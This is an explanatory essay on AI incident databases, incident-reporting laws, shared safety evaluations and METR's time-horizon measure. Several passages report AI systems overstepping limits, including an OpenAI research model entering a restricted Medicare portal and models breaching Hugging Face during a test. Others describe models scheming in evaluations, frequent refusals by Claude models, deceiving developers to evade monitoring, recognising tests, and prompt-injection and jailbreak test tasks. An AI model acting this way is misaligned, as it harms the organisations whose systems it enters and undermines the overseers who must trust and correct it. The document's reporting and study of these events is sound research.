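An incident database collects reports of harm that followed the use of AI systems. Outsiders write most of these reports, whereas a model card contains what the developer chooses to report about a model, usually on the day of its release. The best-known public collections are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC Repository (short for "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies") and the AI incidents monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Some governments now also require companies to report certain incidents, so the definition of an incident has begun to have legal consequences.

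### A database modelled on aviation

Sean McGregor introduced the AI Incident Database (AIID) in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020). McGregor argued that companies kept repeating one another's mistakes because they had no organised record of past failures, whereas commercial aviation had kept one for decades. Aviation investigators record fatal accidents and also minor incidents, such as a cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out. McGregor partly credited this record-keeping for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970.

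McGregor also borrowed from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, which numbers each publicly known software flaw so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same one. AIID numbers its incidents in the same way and files all the documents about an incident under its number. In 2020, for example, incident 3 covered the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX 8 airliners and had 18 reports. People disagreed about how far technology or human error was to blame, and a reader could find both views under that number.

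This design suited the database's first host, the Partnership on AI. Technology companies funded the Partnership, and its board included both companies and non-profit groups. In 2018, one of its working groups considered endorsing a Google competition to reduce bias in image-recognition software, but couldn't agree to because some members doubted that anyone should be improving such software for use on people at all. AIID did not require members to settle such arguments. At first the incidents had no titles, partly because companies and non-profits would have struggled to agree on them.

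The early contributors were a mixed group too. According to the AI Incident Database's account of its history, the initial collection grew from links gathered by Catherine Olsson, an AI researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that nobody will be able to control superintelligent AI. Yet Yampolskiy's incident 1 is about a present harm, YouTube Kids recommending unsuitable videos to children.

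### From a news story to an entry

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a link to a public document, usually a news story, and an editor decides what to do with it. By 2024, 96 named people had submitted reports from about 1,200 websites, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024).

Atherton and McGregor (2026) set out the current rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. An incident is an "alleged harm or near harm" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The AI does not have to malfunction, so a fraud that uses a cloned voice counts. Editors do not decide whether an allegation is true.

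An event usually counts as "near harm" only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously, the event counts when a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not when the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. The rules also normally exclude forecasts, poor benchmark scores and errors that occur only in testing. Editors can file a known danger separately, as an "issue".

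Editors add later articles about an event to its existing entry. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the regulator's notice goes into the same entry. A separate event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm may become a "variant" of the original. Without variants, a popular chatbot that made the same mistake with thousands of users could overwhelm the editors. Entries now have titles and short descriptions, in which editors can use words such as "reportedly" to summarise a dispute without taking a side.

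Outside groups then classify the entries for their own purposes. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm, such as an injury, from intangible harm, which often depends on social norms. The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme records a system's purpose, how it worked and what technical fault may have contributed, and marks each answer as known or possible. Paeth and colleagues reported that the CSET scheme covered 214 of the 750 or more incidents in the AI Incident Database, and the other scheme covered 188. Contributors remain responsible for their own categories, according to the database's page on taxonomies. McGregor hoped that rival schemes would compete for attention, so that nobody would have to agree on a single one.

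The numbered entries and the schemes for classifying them correspond well to Star's loose and tailored versions of a boundary object, respectively. Everyone shares the entries, and a group that cares about discrimination or engineering faults can sort them in its own way.

### The other two collections

According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, AIAAIC began in June 2019 as a private project on risks to reputation and later became a public-interest collection. Its editors choose entries by hand, but its scope is wider than AIID's. It includes controversies as well as incidents, and it covers algorithms and automated systems that may not count as AI.

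The OECD's monitor gathers news stories automatically and uses software to write summaries and explain classifications. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which AI directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The monitor also lists "hazards", which could plausibly lead to such harm but have not done so.

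The OECD's monitor is much larger because it is automated. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) uses a dataset with 7,027 entries from the OECD, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 1,200 from AIID. AIID's incident numbers had passed 1,600 by July 2026. These totals are not comparable because the databases differ in what they count as one incident. AIID's incident 1604, for example, covers OpenAI models' breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) combines that breach with incidents involving models from Meta and Anthropic.

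Automation also produces some strange labels. In December 2025, an automatic system safely landed a plane after an emergency, and the monitor's software labelled this an AI incident. According to the OECD's *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025), the definition of an AI incident covered harm "or its prevention", but the definition does not include prevention.

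How the databases treat hazards matters more to the dispute about AI risk. The OECD lists in its monitor a warning about existential risk that appeared in Anthropic's share prospectus, and it classifies a forecast of economic damage from advanced AI as a hazard. AIID would normally exclude both because they are predictions. People worried about catastrophic risk can therefore find their main concerns in the OECD's collection before any such harm has happened, while in AIID they have to rely mostly on smaller failures that have already occurred.

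### One death, several records

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods and at times discouraged him from confiding in his family.

AIID added the case as incident 1192 on the day of the lawsuit, but dated it to the day of the boy's death. The entry, *16-Year-Old Allegedly Received Suicide Method Guidance from ChatGPT Before Death* (2025), has eight reports. Two are copies of one BBC story, one is a statement by OpenAI, and another opens with a different child's experience, so the total is not a count of independent accounts. Software using a risk classification from MIT placed the case under "overreliance and unsafe use" and marked the harm as unintentional.

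The OECD has at least two entries about one teenager's suicide. *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025) covers the lawsuit, and *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026) covers his mother's campaign the following April for new legislation. Under AIID's rules, the campaign would belong to the original incident. AIAAIC has separate fields for what triggered the news coverage, the ethical issues and the consequences.

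The following readings of the case are inferred from each camp's general position. The present-harms camp can cite it as the death of a vulnerable user of a product already on sale. The catastrophic-risk camp can argue that the alleged failure of ChatGPT's safeguards suggests a company cannot make even its current models behave reliably. Proponents of the normal-technology view can point to the lawsuit and proposed legislation as the usual way societies deal with dangerous products. An accelerationist might reply that one death, however terrible, does not show how often chatbots harm or help people.

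All of them can use the same dates and documents and ignore the MIT label, which the parents would probably dispute because they blame OpenAI's design choices. Rivals can share a repository because they only have to accept that an entry belongs in it. An entry about a biased hiring program doesn't displace one about an AI agent that broke into a company's servers, whereas the writers of a model card or a law have to decide which concerns come first.

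### Who uses the databases

Even before the database was published, large accounting firms, law firms and research institutes had asked McGregor to collaborate. Later uses have been just as varied. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) uses all three collections to study 1,331 incidents involving children. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclosed in filings to the American financial regulator. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, includes AIID's figures in an index of incidents.

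This is good evidence that people in different professions can use the same entries for different work. The evidence that opposed camps do so is weaker and comes mainly from AIID's founding, when one collection combined Yampolskiy's links with contributions from the Partnership's divided membership.

### What the counts cannot show

The AI Incident Database describes its contents as representative of "public incidents", not of everything that has gone wrong. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) divides the path from a harm to a database entry into six stages. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record the incident and report it. A database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. Losses compound across the stages, so if half of the remaining cases passed each one, fewer than 2% would reach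 the database.

The incidents that reach a database are not a random sample. A sudden, dramatic harm to an English speaker with the means to complain is much more likely to appear than a gradual harm to someone without those means. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* gives dependence on a chatbot as an example of a harm that rarely produces a single reportable event. The study also contains no accounts from children themselves, because every report came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform.

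Incident counts also don't account for how much people use AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes two biases that work in opposite directions. Public attention to AI tends to grow with its use, so journalists may report more incidents even if the technology is no more dangerous. Later, as AI becomes routine, they may stop covering failures that would once have made the news. A rise or fall in the number of incidents is therefore weak evidence that AI is becoming more or less dangerous.

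Aviation's voluntary reports have a similar problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that NASA warns against using its confidential reporting system to estimate how often incidents happen. McGregor's 81-fold improvement was measurable only because other records showed how many miles passengers had flown. AI companies know how many people use their products and how often their systems fail, but they publish little of this data.

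Comparisons within a database can mislead for the same reason. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests checking how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain an apparent difference. For a risk ratio *RR*, the minimum strength is *RR* + √(*RR*(*RR* − 1)). If highly automated systems seemed to cause harm twice as often as closely supervised ones, a factor linked to both automation and harm by a ratio of about 3.4 could explain the whole difference. The paper also warns that missing reports widen the range of possible answers, and recommends that researchers get failure rates directly from the organisations that use the systems.

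Some harms don't divide neatly into events. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Some families lost their children to foster care, and the government eventually resigned. It is unclear when the harm began or ended, or whether it was one incident or thousands. AIID has a single entry for it, so a simple count gives the scandal the same weight as one bad translation. Raw totals therefore badly understate institutional harms like this one, which are central to the present-harms camp's case.

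The databases are better at showing that a failure is possible than at showing how common it is. An engineer who finds one well-documented case can test for it without knowing the national rate. Paeth and colleagues doubt that more reports would remove all the uncertainty, because companies may not have kept the relevant logs and nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI.

### When a definition decides who must report

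Researchers broadly support incident reporting, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that their proposals had different and sometimes conflicting goals. A public database can accommodate this disagreement, but a law has to specify which events a company must report and by when.

The OECD published a reporting framework in 2025 to help countries and industries record incidents in the same way. The framework is voluntary and, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), uses the OECD's existing definition of an incident. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" involving high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". The table compares how the definitions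 would treat the same events.

| Event | AIID incident | OECD incident | EU serious incident | California critical safety incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person dies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only through loss of control of a model, tampering with or theft of its weights, or a wider catastrophe |
| A hiring program discriminates | Yes, if it affected identifiable applicants | Yes | Yes, if it breaches EU law protecting fundamental rights | No |
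| AI damages property | Yes | Yes | If the harm is serious | Only in a catastrophe, such as one costing over $1 billion |
| Someone narrowly prevents an accident | Yes | No, a hazard | No | No |
| A model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, and nobody is hurt | Usually an issue | Usually a hazard | No | Yes, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk |
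| Deadline | None | None | For high-risk systems, 15 days, or less for deaths and infrastructure failures | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |

New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's definition but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state's definition covers defamation by a chatbot, wrongful rejection by a lender's algorithm, or most deepfakes and AI-assisted fraud. Raine's death would probably be excluded too, because his parents allege unsafe advice, not a loss of control. The EU's wording fits his death better, though a company could still dispute whether its chatbot led to it.

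Under California's definition, a model's deception can count as a critical safety incident before anyone is hurt, which gives the catastrophic-risk camp something close to aviation's near-miss reports. The present-harms camp gets no equivalent, partly because other laws cover some of those harms. California has a separate statute on companion chatbots and suicide, and older discrimination laws still apply. But a count of critical safety incidents would leave out most of what the databases contain, so it would not measure all the harm AI does.

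Compulsory reports should be more informative than press stories. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases lack details only companies have, and that a draft EU code of practice called for the chain of events and an analysis of its causes. But fewer people will see these reports. California exempts them from its public-records law and plans to publish only anonymised annual summaries. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, recommend combining compulsory reports with voluntary ones and reports from citizens, which would leave outsiders some evidence of their own.

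### OpenAI's disclosures and the Medicare breach

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. These were its first reports under a new disclosure framework, according to Forlini (2026) in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. OpenAI was also introducing a new internal process for staff to report safety problems, as Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more cases. It rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

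These disclosures do not show that OpenAI's agents misbehave more than its competitors' agents. A company that searches its logs carefully and publishes the results will look worse than one that does neither. OpenAI also decides what to disclose and how to rate it, so its reports have some of the same weaknesses as its system cards. Still, journalists would have had little chance of discovering many of these cases.

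The breach of an Australian government website caused the greatest political trouble. On 18 June, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, 84 days later, on 10 September. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). The government said the model had accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026).

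The breach became public about two weeks after OpenAI's notice. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected. Emails and text messages later revealed delays and worries inside the government too, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

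The breach would easily qualify under AIID's rules, because an AI system gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's files. California's definition probably would not cover a similar breach there, because nobody is known to have been injured and the damage was far below a billion dollars. The 15-day deadline would have started only if the model had also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

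## Safety evaluations shared by labs and governments

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. A reader who doubts the results in a system card has to retest the model. Since 2023, several governments have set up institutes that run their own tests, sometimes before a model's public release. Companies, governments and independent researchers often use the same test questions and software, although they want the results for different reasons.

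### The parts of an evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute released its testing software, Inspect, for free in May 2024. The software's guide, also titled *Inspect*, divides an evaluation into three parts. The dataset contains the tasks, each with an input for the model and a target, which is either the right answer or guidance for the grader. The solver controls how the model tackles the task. A simple solver sends the question and collects the reply, while others prompt the model to reason step by step or give it tools so it can work as an agent. The scorer grades the result, either by matching text or by using another model.

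The guide's example is the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to find out whether someone understands that other people can hold false beliefs. In one item, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The question is where Hannah will look for it, and the correct answer is "pantry" because she moved it herself. The solver prompts the model to reason, answer and then criticise its answer. A model grades the replies because they may be wordy. To repeat the test on another company's model, the tester mainly has to change the model's name in the command.

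Testers also need something to compare a score with. Inspect lets a person attempt the same computing tasks as the model, which provides a human baseline, and testers can run the same test on older models. The software logs each run, so testers can check whether a low score came from the model or from a fault in the test.

### Testing a model before release

Institutes need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. At Britain's AI summit in November 2023, 11 countries and the leading companies agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations, according to a later UK AISI account. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that housed the US institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give the institute access to their major new models before and after release.

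The British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release in December 2024. They had access for a limited period, and NIST describes their tests as "separate but complementary". Engineers and subject specialists from both institutes ran the tests and gave OpenAI their findings before the release. The institutes were not regulators, so OpenAI could decide how to respond.

The institutes and OpenAI could both benefit without agreeing about the danger. The institutes could examine a new model early, and OpenAI got expert criticism and could tell customers that two governments had checked its product. Google similarly cited AISI when it defended its conduct over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

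### Agreeing how to test

Inspect is used well beyond the British government. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* quotes a staff member at METR, a non-profit that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, calling Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, abandoned its own software after trying Inspect for three months. Other governments have also adopted it. More than 240 people have contributed to the code, and a companion collection offers over 200 ready-made evaluations.

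Inspect standardizes how people run and record tests, the kind of methods standardization Grinnell achieved with his rules for field notes. When the institute released the software, the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* predicted "a consistent approach to AI safety evaluations around the world". One person may use Inspect because they fear a model will deceive its makers, and another to see whether a product beats a rival's. But its best-documented users are organizations that study severe risks, so Inspect is better evidence of cooperation between governments, companies and researchers than of cooperation between the catastrophic-risk and present-harms camps.

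Ten governments and the institutes they sponsor have come close to saying explicitly that evaluators can share methods without sharing a purpose. Their international network, founded in November 2024, includes Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises what members agreed after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. They agreed that evaluators should state their objective before they start, explain their methods so that others can repeat the test, and estimate the uncertainty in their results. Members and companies left open whether an evaluation should begin with a "risk model", a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm in the real world.

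They also left open how much to publish about dangerous abilities and how flexible a common report template should be. By the time they met in Seoul in 2026, they had completed a first guide to best practice. It covers how to choose benchmarks, which settings make results comparable, and how to find faults in a test, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

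### Same model, different scores

The network's joint exercises show how much work it takes to agree even on method. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran easy public benchmarks on one openly available model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to learn about testing rather than about the model. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that all three gave the model eight worked examples before asking it to solve school mathematics problems. The American institute recorded a score of 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. The teams then shared their code and read the transcripts together. They found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different methods to extract the final answer. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

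A test of reading comprehension produced a gap that was harder to remove. The American institute told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two institutes gave only basic instructions. On a 100-point measure of accuracy, the model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the British one. None of these scores is wrong, because the right method depends partly on the purpose of the test. Someone worried about a determined criminal wants to know the best performance anyone can get from a model, whereas a hospital may care more about what its staff will get in ordinary use. This makes it harder to separate how the work is done from why in AI testing than it was in Grinnell's field notes. The choice of method can have serious consequences when a result falls near a company's threshold for dangerous ability.

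In 2025, the network ran a larger exercise on AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Some tasks were plainly criminal. Others were innocent but required the agent to read a file containing a planted instruction, such as an order to send the user's money to a stranger. Still others were risky unless the agent asked for clarification or left out private details.

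One agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average across languages, and the other passed about 23%. Pass rates were only slightly higher in English overall, and no higher in some categories. People and two other AI models judged the agents' work. The AI judges disagreed with the people in about 23% and 28% of cases, usually by being more lenient. In one task, a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, and the AI judges classified the request as harmless.

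The human judges also disagreed over whether an agent could send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and whether unblocking a website was always unsafe. In doubtful cases, some chose pass or fail where others preferred "not applicable". People who disagree about what is safe can record different results on the same scoring sheet.

The pass rate also combined two kinds of failure. In the ambiguous tasks, an agent failed if it did something harmful or if it couldn't get the tools to work. Agents often failed to complete harmless tasks, about 30% of the time in English. A low score could therefore mean that an agent was dangerous or merely incompetent, and a regulator would want to respond differently to each.

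In the cybersecurity part of a joint exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two models the same hacking tasks and varied the settings. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that raising the amount of text a model could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words) produced almost no extra successes. The models ran into software faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low, although the tasks were still solvable and a better agent might have found another way.

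### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested two Claude models and compared them with four of its own. Both companies relaxed some model safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

Claude did well on tests in which a user tries to make a model disobey its original instructions or reveal a secret password. It was worse at resisting jailbreaks than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. In tests for scheming, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of bad behaviour. Letting a model reason before it answered did not always help, since Claude Opus 4 schemed more when it could reason.

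The companies' models differed most in how they handled uncertainty. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of difficult factual questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers. OpenAI accepted that the Claude models' refusals showed awareness of their uncertainty, but thought there were too many for the models to be useful and recommended that Anthropic look into them. The test cannot show which behaviour is better, because that depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

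OpenAI warned against exact comparisons between its models and Claude. Its testers had written some of the trick conversations while looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, then replayed them to Claude. Claude may have scored well on those tests partly because the attacks weren't designed for it. Automated grading also introduced errors, and in one jailbreak test Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for them.

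Anthropic tested OpenAI's models on some unfamiliar subjects, including whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior". It also found that the models could be better at refusing to help with misuse. OpenAI replied that most of the problems matched its existing research priorities and that GPT-5, which it had released in the meantime, was better. OpenAI could therefore use a rival's criticism both to improve its models and to advertise a new one.

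OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without much trust between them. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier that month because OpenAI had allegedly broken its terms of service. Even so, both companies published their results. Anthropic said it expected closely coordinated exercises to remain "a small part" of its safety testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. OpenAI thought more standardization would make such exercises easier and that the American and British institutes could help.

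### The institutes lose the word "safety"

Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, asked whether politics would hamper the institutes' cooperation just as it was beginning. Three bodies changed their names within about a year. In February 2025, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. On 3 June, the US Department of Commerce announced it would turn its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which it called "pro-innovation, pro-science". In December, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the network's new name to its "evolving priorities" and lists the United States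 as a member.

Testing continued under the new names. In 2026, UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was significantly better than earlier models at multi-step simulated cyberattacks. Evaluations were also central to CAISI's planned work. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for testing AI for national security risks and evaluating it to ensure that it protected free speech and "American values". Officials who disliked talk of AI safety could therefore support much of the same technical work for their own reasons.

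This suggests, but does not establish, that testing survived partly because politicians could restate its purpose. It may also have survived because the institutes already had trained staff, public software and agreements with companies. Governments would also want to know whether a model could break into their computers, whatever the testing body was called. No institute kept its old name and mission under a hostile government, so there is no comparison to show whether testing would have survived without a restated purpose.

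The changes may also have had drawbacks. The United States helped lead the network's pilot in 2024 but is not among the listed participants in the 2025 exercise on agents. An institute devoted to security has more reason to test for hacking than for discrimination. The present-harms camp therefore probably had more to lose from the new names than the catastrophic-risk camp, which shares national security officials' interest in cyberattacks and weapons.

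### Voluntary access or a licence?

In June 2026, an American executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

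*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis on the legal website Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice. Events give this view some support, because a company that has just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market has good reason to treat a voluntary request as a condition of release.

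However, the order itself did not require anyone to get permission, and the department acted against Anthropic under its export powers. Two cases in one summer may be too few to show a settled system. Companies applying for a licence can normally find out what they have to do to get one, but in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. If outsiders don't know which tests the government runs or what result would delay a release, they cannot use its decisions as a common measure of risk.

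### Borrowed authority

Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that evaluations already have more authority than they deserve, because politicians and companies treat them as technical standards, like those for medical devices or food safety. NIST defines such a standard as an "agreed-upon way to carry out a technical process", which experts develop and a recognised professional body typically approves. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, has voting procedures and rules to balance participants' interests. Most industries agree on a standard before testing products against it, but in AI, developers and researchers often publish a test first, and others come to treat it as the standard.

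Abdu and Jacobs argue that this gives companies power in two ways. There are many benchmarks and little agreement about which to use, so a company can choose the ones that suit it. A company that writes tests for child safety, bias or election misinformation can also begin to look like an authority on those subjects, though people who have worked on them for decades may have had no say. Choosing a test also involves political decisions, such as whose safety counts and which languages to include, and a numerical score can hide these decisions.

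Abdu and Jacobs cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told a Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was in its infancy compared with the testing of aeroplanes and cars. Amodei asked for money for research on measurement, so that testing and auditing would work. Abdu and Jacobs see this as a way to delay regulation and keep technical experts at the centre of it. Even if it served those ends, Amodei's factual claim was sound. More than a year later, three government institutes gave one model the same school mathematics problems and initially got scores more than five points apart.

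Abdu and Jacobs concede that real standards have many of the same faults. Firms have used them for marketing and to keep out competitors, and around the 1980s groups of companies began to set standards without wider consultation. Abdu and Jacobs therefore do not expect more formal evaluations to settle political disputes about AI. They want governments to keep testing, but they want standards to be agreed before the tests, with independent experts and the public taking part.

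The network's best-practice guide partly addresses them. Public institutes in many countries agreed on it, and companies and civil society groups attended the meeting in Seoul. But the guide is about how to run a test well. Someone still has to decide how much danger is acceptable, and the technical institutes have no special claim to decide this for everyone else.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

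A different criticism came from researchers concerned with catastrophic risks, several of whom worked at the non-profit Center for AI Safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether benchmarks that researchers call safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. If they do, a company can train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety.

They took 26 chat models and arranged their scores on 12 tests of general ability in a table, *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests, *PC*₁, on which the models differed most. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation. The capability score of model *i* is (*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ. They then checked how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each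 safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to be less safe. They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, for research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
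| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people equally by age, gender and race | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoiding bias when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
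| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

The charge thus holds for only some benchmarks. Most of the bias tests, which matter especially to the present-harms camp, measured something distinct from general capability. But scores on QuALITY, which comes from a line of research that the catastrophic-risk camp values, correlated strongly with general capability. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good, since a badly designed test might also have one.

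A high correlation does not make a test useless either. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions may well be safer to consult, even if it improved only because its developer made it larger. In that case, it would be a mistake to credit safety research for the improvement. The criticism matters less for government institutes' hacking tests, because these are supposed to measure capability and nobody presents a higher score as an improvement in safety.

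Later research on agents gives another reason not to equate safety with capability. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports early evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models can be easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found serious faults, many of which they think researchers can fix. They recommend that designers state what a test cannot measure, estimate probabilities better, and show how the score relates to real-world harm. This last step is close to the "risk model" that the institutes' network has not agreed on.

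Models now often recognise when someone is testing them, so a lab and a government can agree on a score and still disagree about whether it shows how the model behaves with real users. For this reason, one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

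## METR's time-horizon graph

METR, the non-profit that uses Inspect to test AI agents, also publishes the best-known graph of AI progress. It plots each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. Horizons have grown from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about a working week for the best models of late 2026. Forecasters who expect superintelligence soon cite the graph, and so do people who think those forecasts are wildly wrong.

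### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. It used 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and getting a 30-fold speedup from a program that tests financial trades takes eight hours.

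METR then timed skilled people doing the tasks. They had about five years' relevant experience on average, and made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human times.

Each model attempted each task about eight times. Models usually succeeded on short tasks and failed on long ones, so Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's results:

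*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The same curve gives stricter horizons, such as the 80% horizon, which with natural logarithms is *h* ÷ 4^(1/*β*), or a fifth of *h* if *β* is about 0.86. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

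Finally, METR plotted the horizons against the models' release dates. The 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). OpenAI's o3, one of the best models of early 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes.

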